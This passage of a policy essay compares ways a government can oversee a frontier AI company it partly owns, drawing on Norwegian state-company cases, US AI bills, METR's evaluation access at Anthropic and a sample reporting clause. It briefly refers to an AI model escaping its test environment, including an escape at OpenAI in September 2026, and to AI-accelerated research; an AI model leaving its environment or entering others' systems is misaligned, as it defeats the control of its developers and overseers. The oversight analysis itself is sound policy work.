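| June 1987 | About NOK 9 billion | Statoil's board |
| September 1987 | NOK 10.6 billion | The board, and by the end of the month the newspapers |
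| April 1988 | More than NOK 12 billion | A new board and chief executive |

Article 10 gave the politicians a warning. The plan of early 1987 put the cost well above the figure the Storting had approved, although some of the difference was inflation. But within months that estimate was almost NOK 4 billion too low. An overrun of this size was surely an essential change of plan, which the board had to submit, but it did not have the figures. The government's later report found that management had known since 1985 that the project would exceed its budget. Arve Johnsen, the chief executive, disputed this and wrote that the first signs came in early 1987. Even on his account, the board waited months for the new estimate, though it heard in April that some tenders were far over budget.

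A politician on the board would probably not have helped. The deputy chair, Vidkunn Hveding, had been petroleum minister in 1981–83, when Statoil received all three instructions. He knew the company and had shown no reluctance to control it, but he depended on the same management reports as the other directors.

The duty also made it harder for the minister to avoid blame for the failure. The Auditor General criticised the petroleum ministry and its minister as well as the company. The Conservative leader threatened to bring down the prime minister, Gro Harlem Brundtland, unless she dismissed either the petroleum minister or Johnsen. Six directors resigned in November 1987, and Johnsen offered his own resignation two days later.

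Political approval had not made the project sounder. Kåre Willoch, the Conservative prime minister at the time, claimed he accepted the expansion to avoid a dispute that could have brought down his coalition, according to *Statoil's Mongstad story*. Stangeland adds that regional policy played a part. A submission duty lets elected politicians stop a bad project, but they can also approve one for reasons that have little to do with its merits.

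### The duties that apply today

Norway still has submission duties, mainly in companies with no private shareholders. Some of these, including Bane NOR and the power grid company Statnett, are state enterprises, a type of company that only the state can own. Under section 23 of the State Enterprises Act, the board must write to the ministry before it decides anything likely to significantly affect the enterprise's purpose or change its nature. The board must also send the ministry the minutes of its meetings, but the Norwegian Government does not normally consider these enough to keep the owner informed about a specific matter.

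Petoro, the wholly state-owned company that manages the state's own shares in oil and gas fields, has a duty closer to the one in article 10. The Petroleum Act requires Petoro's board to put matters of major political or social importance before the shareholders' meeting.

Section 23 would be a poor template for an AI developer. Its wording would cover a decision to stop building models and rent out the data centres instead, but probably not the release of a dangerous new model, because releasing models is what the company exists to do. Article 10 is more useful because it listed the decisions the government cared about.

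Any such duty is harder to design when the company also has private shareholders. The board of a listed company cannot put a secret plan before the shareholders' meeting without making it public, and showing it only to the ministry would give one owner more information than the others. In a Delaware company, the government would normally have to negotiate the duty with the board and write it into the charter or a separate contract.

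### Formal instructions every year

The Norwegian health ministry uses the shareholders' meeting more than most ministries do. The state owns four regional health authorities, which own the public hospitals. The ministry gives each authority formal requirements every year, through meetings and a document that sets conditions for its funding. A special law also reserves certain decisions for the owner.

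It still did not hear about serious faults in Helseplattformen, a patient record system for hospitals, family doctors and municipalities in central Norway. St. Olavs hospital in Trondheim began using the system in November 2022. Riksrevisjonen, the Office of the Auditor General, later found that people working on the project had known of the faults, but nobody had reported them up the chain of command before the launch. The system endangered patients, made treatment less efficient and cost more than planned. The auditors gave its planning and introduction their most severe grade of criticism.

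The ministry owned the regional authority, the authority owned the hospital, and people further down knew about the faults. An owner can use yearly instructions to set out what it wants from a company, but they do not make a project team report a problem to its superiors. An instruction could require such reporting, but the team would still have to recognise the fault as serious and be willing to delay a launch that its managers wanted.

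The next launch, at the hospitals in Møre og Romsdal, caused fewer problems. St. Olavs had shared its experience, and the testing, training and risk assessments had improved. The ministry and the regional authority had also acted to correct the faults, but much of the improvement seems to have come from people who had already used the system.

At an AI company, a detailed yearly instruction could be out of date within months. A government that told a developer each January which cybersecurity tests to run might find by the summer that the newest models passed all of them and were still dangerous. A general rule, such as a ban on releasing any model that fails the company's own safety tests, would last longer. The minister would be responsible for the rule and the board for applying it, whereas a new order for every model would make it less clear who was responsible for what.

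### Laws that apply without ownership

The Norwegian state's policy is to use tools other than ownership, such as legislation, for aims unrelated to its goal as an owner. In 2021 it used the Security Act, which lets the government prevent activities that threaten national security, to block the sale of a company in which it had no shares. The British engineering group Rolls-Royce had agreed to sell Bergen Engines, a Norwegian engine maker whose customers included the Norwegian navy, to the Russian-controlled group TMH. The government stopped the sale in March, about seven weeks after Rolls-Royce announced it, because the engines and technology could have strengthened Russia's armed forces. Rolls-Royce later sold the company to a British buyer.

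A similar law could cover one of the larger gaps in a shareholder's control over an AI company, which is that the company can sell a subsidiary or a copy of a model's weights without a shareholders' vote. The government would answer openly for its decision, and the courts could review it. Rolls-Royce had announced its sale, but an AI developer might license its weights in secret. The government would need a rule requiring companies to report such deals in advance, or intelligence good enough to detect them.

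American states have started by requiring AI developers to report incidents. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives large frontier developers 15 days to report critical safety incidents to the state. From January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require reports within 72 hours. OpenAI took longer than either limit to tell Australia about the Medicare breach, doing so 29 days after documenting it. However, California's law mainly covers incidents that involve death, injury or an increased risk of catastrophe, so the breach might not have qualified. Even if it had, a report to California would not have alerted the Australian agency.

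Three proposals in the US Congress go much further. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous AI models. None had become law by early December 2026.

| Proposal | Main power | Who tests the models |
|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act | The government must approve an advanced model before its release | Independent organisations |
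| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Models must meet government safety standards; the government can limit how fast capabilities grow | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| FRONTIER Act | The government can block dangerous models, but sets no binding federal safety standards | Independent organisations |

The SAFE AI Act would recover the most of the control that an owner gives up by not having a board seat. Its evaluators would test models before a company's own staff began using them, and neither shareholders nor directors normally decide when that use begins. The government could also in effect ban fully automated AI research by requiring human oversight. A director with one vote in nine could not impose the testing or the oversight.

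Hashim and colleagues think the draft's biggest problem is its timing. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately, but most other measures would take effect only after 18 months, and several generations of models could appear in that time. In the shorter term, the White House SI Force, a federal body for advanced AI, has given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors.

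Approval laws bring back a lot of political influence. A Commerce Secretary who can block a release could also delay releases by a company that has annoyed the president. But the government already influences releases informally, and the MONITOR Act would in effect turn the Trump administration's current practice into a formal licensing system. A company can challenge a written refusal in court more easily than it can resist informal pressure.

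A government also has to use its legal powers. The Norwegian state owns all of the grid company Statnett, receives its board minutes and regulates the electricity industry. Riksrevisjonen, the national audit office, still found that the grid lacked capacity and that the energy ministry had not made the necessary changes. It judged that regulation and control of Statnett and the other grid companies had done too little to get investments made on time.

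### Access by agreement

In 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, learned far more about Anthropic than a Norwegian ministry usually learns about a company it owns. Abdullahi (2026) reported in *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* that METR's researchers could use internal systems much as staff did. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent more than 11 weeks at the company between August and October. They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on test results, computing power, staffing and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic let it use the company's models for free.

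METR estimated how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. It concluded that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, although the true figure could be closer to 1.3 or 3 times. A director could hardly have got such an estimate from quarterly meetings. The director could have asked for one but would have needed people with the time and skill to make it.

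METR's researchers also read the private version of Anthropic's August risk report. The public version stated that AI was speeding up research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and considered it plausible that the company had passed that level. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's models of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. An owner who had read only the public report would have been more confident than Anthropic was that the speedup was still below two.

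Outsiders cannot check most of this. Under the agreement, Anthropic could redact any non-public information before publication. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers move faster. METR could publish its main conclusions, state that Anthropic had made redactions, and report whether its findings depended on them. It also published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss.

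That table would be a useful model for governments. Norway's trade minister refused to give the Storting the records of her ministry's talks with Telenor about Myanmar. She could have protected the company's secrets and still listed the kinds of evidence her ministry had seen and the conclusions based on it. A government with METR's access could read everything and make redactions only in the version it published.

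Access granted by agreement with a company is too slow for emergencies. METR published its assessment of the July models on 5 November, 16 weeks after the date the assessment covered. METR also gained no right to stop anything, so Anthropic's board and executives remained responsible for every decision. This arrangement keeps party politics out of those decisions, but the company can refuse to renew the agreement when it expects an unwelcome result.

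Companies may agree to such access even when the other side owns no shares. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot, begun in February 2026, in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw reasoning the models write out before they answer. A government that owned shares in a listed developer would have to be more careful than METR, because the information could move the share price. It would do better to send a safety agency that neither votes nor trades the shares.

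### How the instruments compare

The table assumes a frontier AI company in which the state holds a majority and private investors own the rest.

| Instrument | What the government recovers | How fast it works | Who answers for the decision | How much politics it brings back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Submission duty | Advance notice, and a chance to delay or change listed decisions | Days to weeks, if the board knows the facts | The board, and the minister once the minister has approved or altered a plan | Moderate; high if ministers alter plans often |
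| Yearly formal instructions | Control over general priorities and limits | Once a year, or at least two weeks for an extra meeting | The minister for the instruction, the board for carrying it out | High if they concern individual models |
| Incident-reporting law | Knowledge of serious failures | 72 hours in New York, 15 days in California | The company for reporting, the authorities for their response | Low |
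| Approval law with evaluators inside the company | Knowledge of models before use, and power to block them | Before use or release; emergency orders could be faster | The regulator and the responsible minister | High, but open to review in court |
| Agreed access | Detailed knowledge of models and research | Weeks or months | The company | Low |

None of these instruments would let a government halt a model within minutes. An approval law would restore the most power, whether or not the government owned shares. A submission duty is the most useful addition an owner can make through the articles, provided it also covers facts the board has not heard.

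### A sample submission clause

The clause below is an illustration that no company has adopted. It takes its list of matters from article 10 but sends them to a public safety agency, called the Reviewer, so that a listed company would not have to disclose its plans to all shareholders. The Reviewer can make the company wait up to 35 days, long enough for the government to use its legal powers or, at a Norwegian company, to demand a shareholders' meeting.

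> 1. The board shall submit these matters to the Reviewer in writing before the company carries them out:
>    - a training run that the company expects to produce a model more capable than any it has tested
>    - the first use of such a model by staff, and its first release to customers
>    - any sale, licence or transfer of model weights outside the company, including by a subsidiary
>    - the resumption of work halted after an incident described in paragraph 4
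>    - essential changes to the company's safety policy or to a plan it has already submitted
> 2. Within seven days, the Reviewer may require the company to wait for up to 35 further days. If the Reviewer does not reply, the company may proceed.
> 3. The company may stop a model, restrict its use or strengthen security at once, but shall notify the Reviewer within 24 hours.
> 4. The chief executive shall notify the Reviewer if someone steals model weights, or if a model leaves its test environment or enters another party's systems without permission. Notice is due within 24 hours after an employee responsible for safety or security learns of the incident, whether or not the board knows.
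> 5. Any employee may tell the Reviewer that the company has not submitted or reported a matter. The company shall not penalise an employee who does so in good faith.
> 6. The Reviewer shall keep the information confidential and shall not vote or trade the state's shares. It may inform the minister if it believes that the government should act.

Paragraphs 4 and 5 address the failure at Mongstad, where management knew about the overrun long before the board did. If OpenAI had been under this clause in 2026, it would have had to report the Medicare breach by 13 August at the latest, four weeks before it contacted Australia. The Reviewer could also have examined OpenAI's plans to resume training after the escape of 20 September. The company would still judge which training runs were likely to produce a more capable model, so the Reviewer would see a run that went unexpectedly well only when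 staff were about to use the result.
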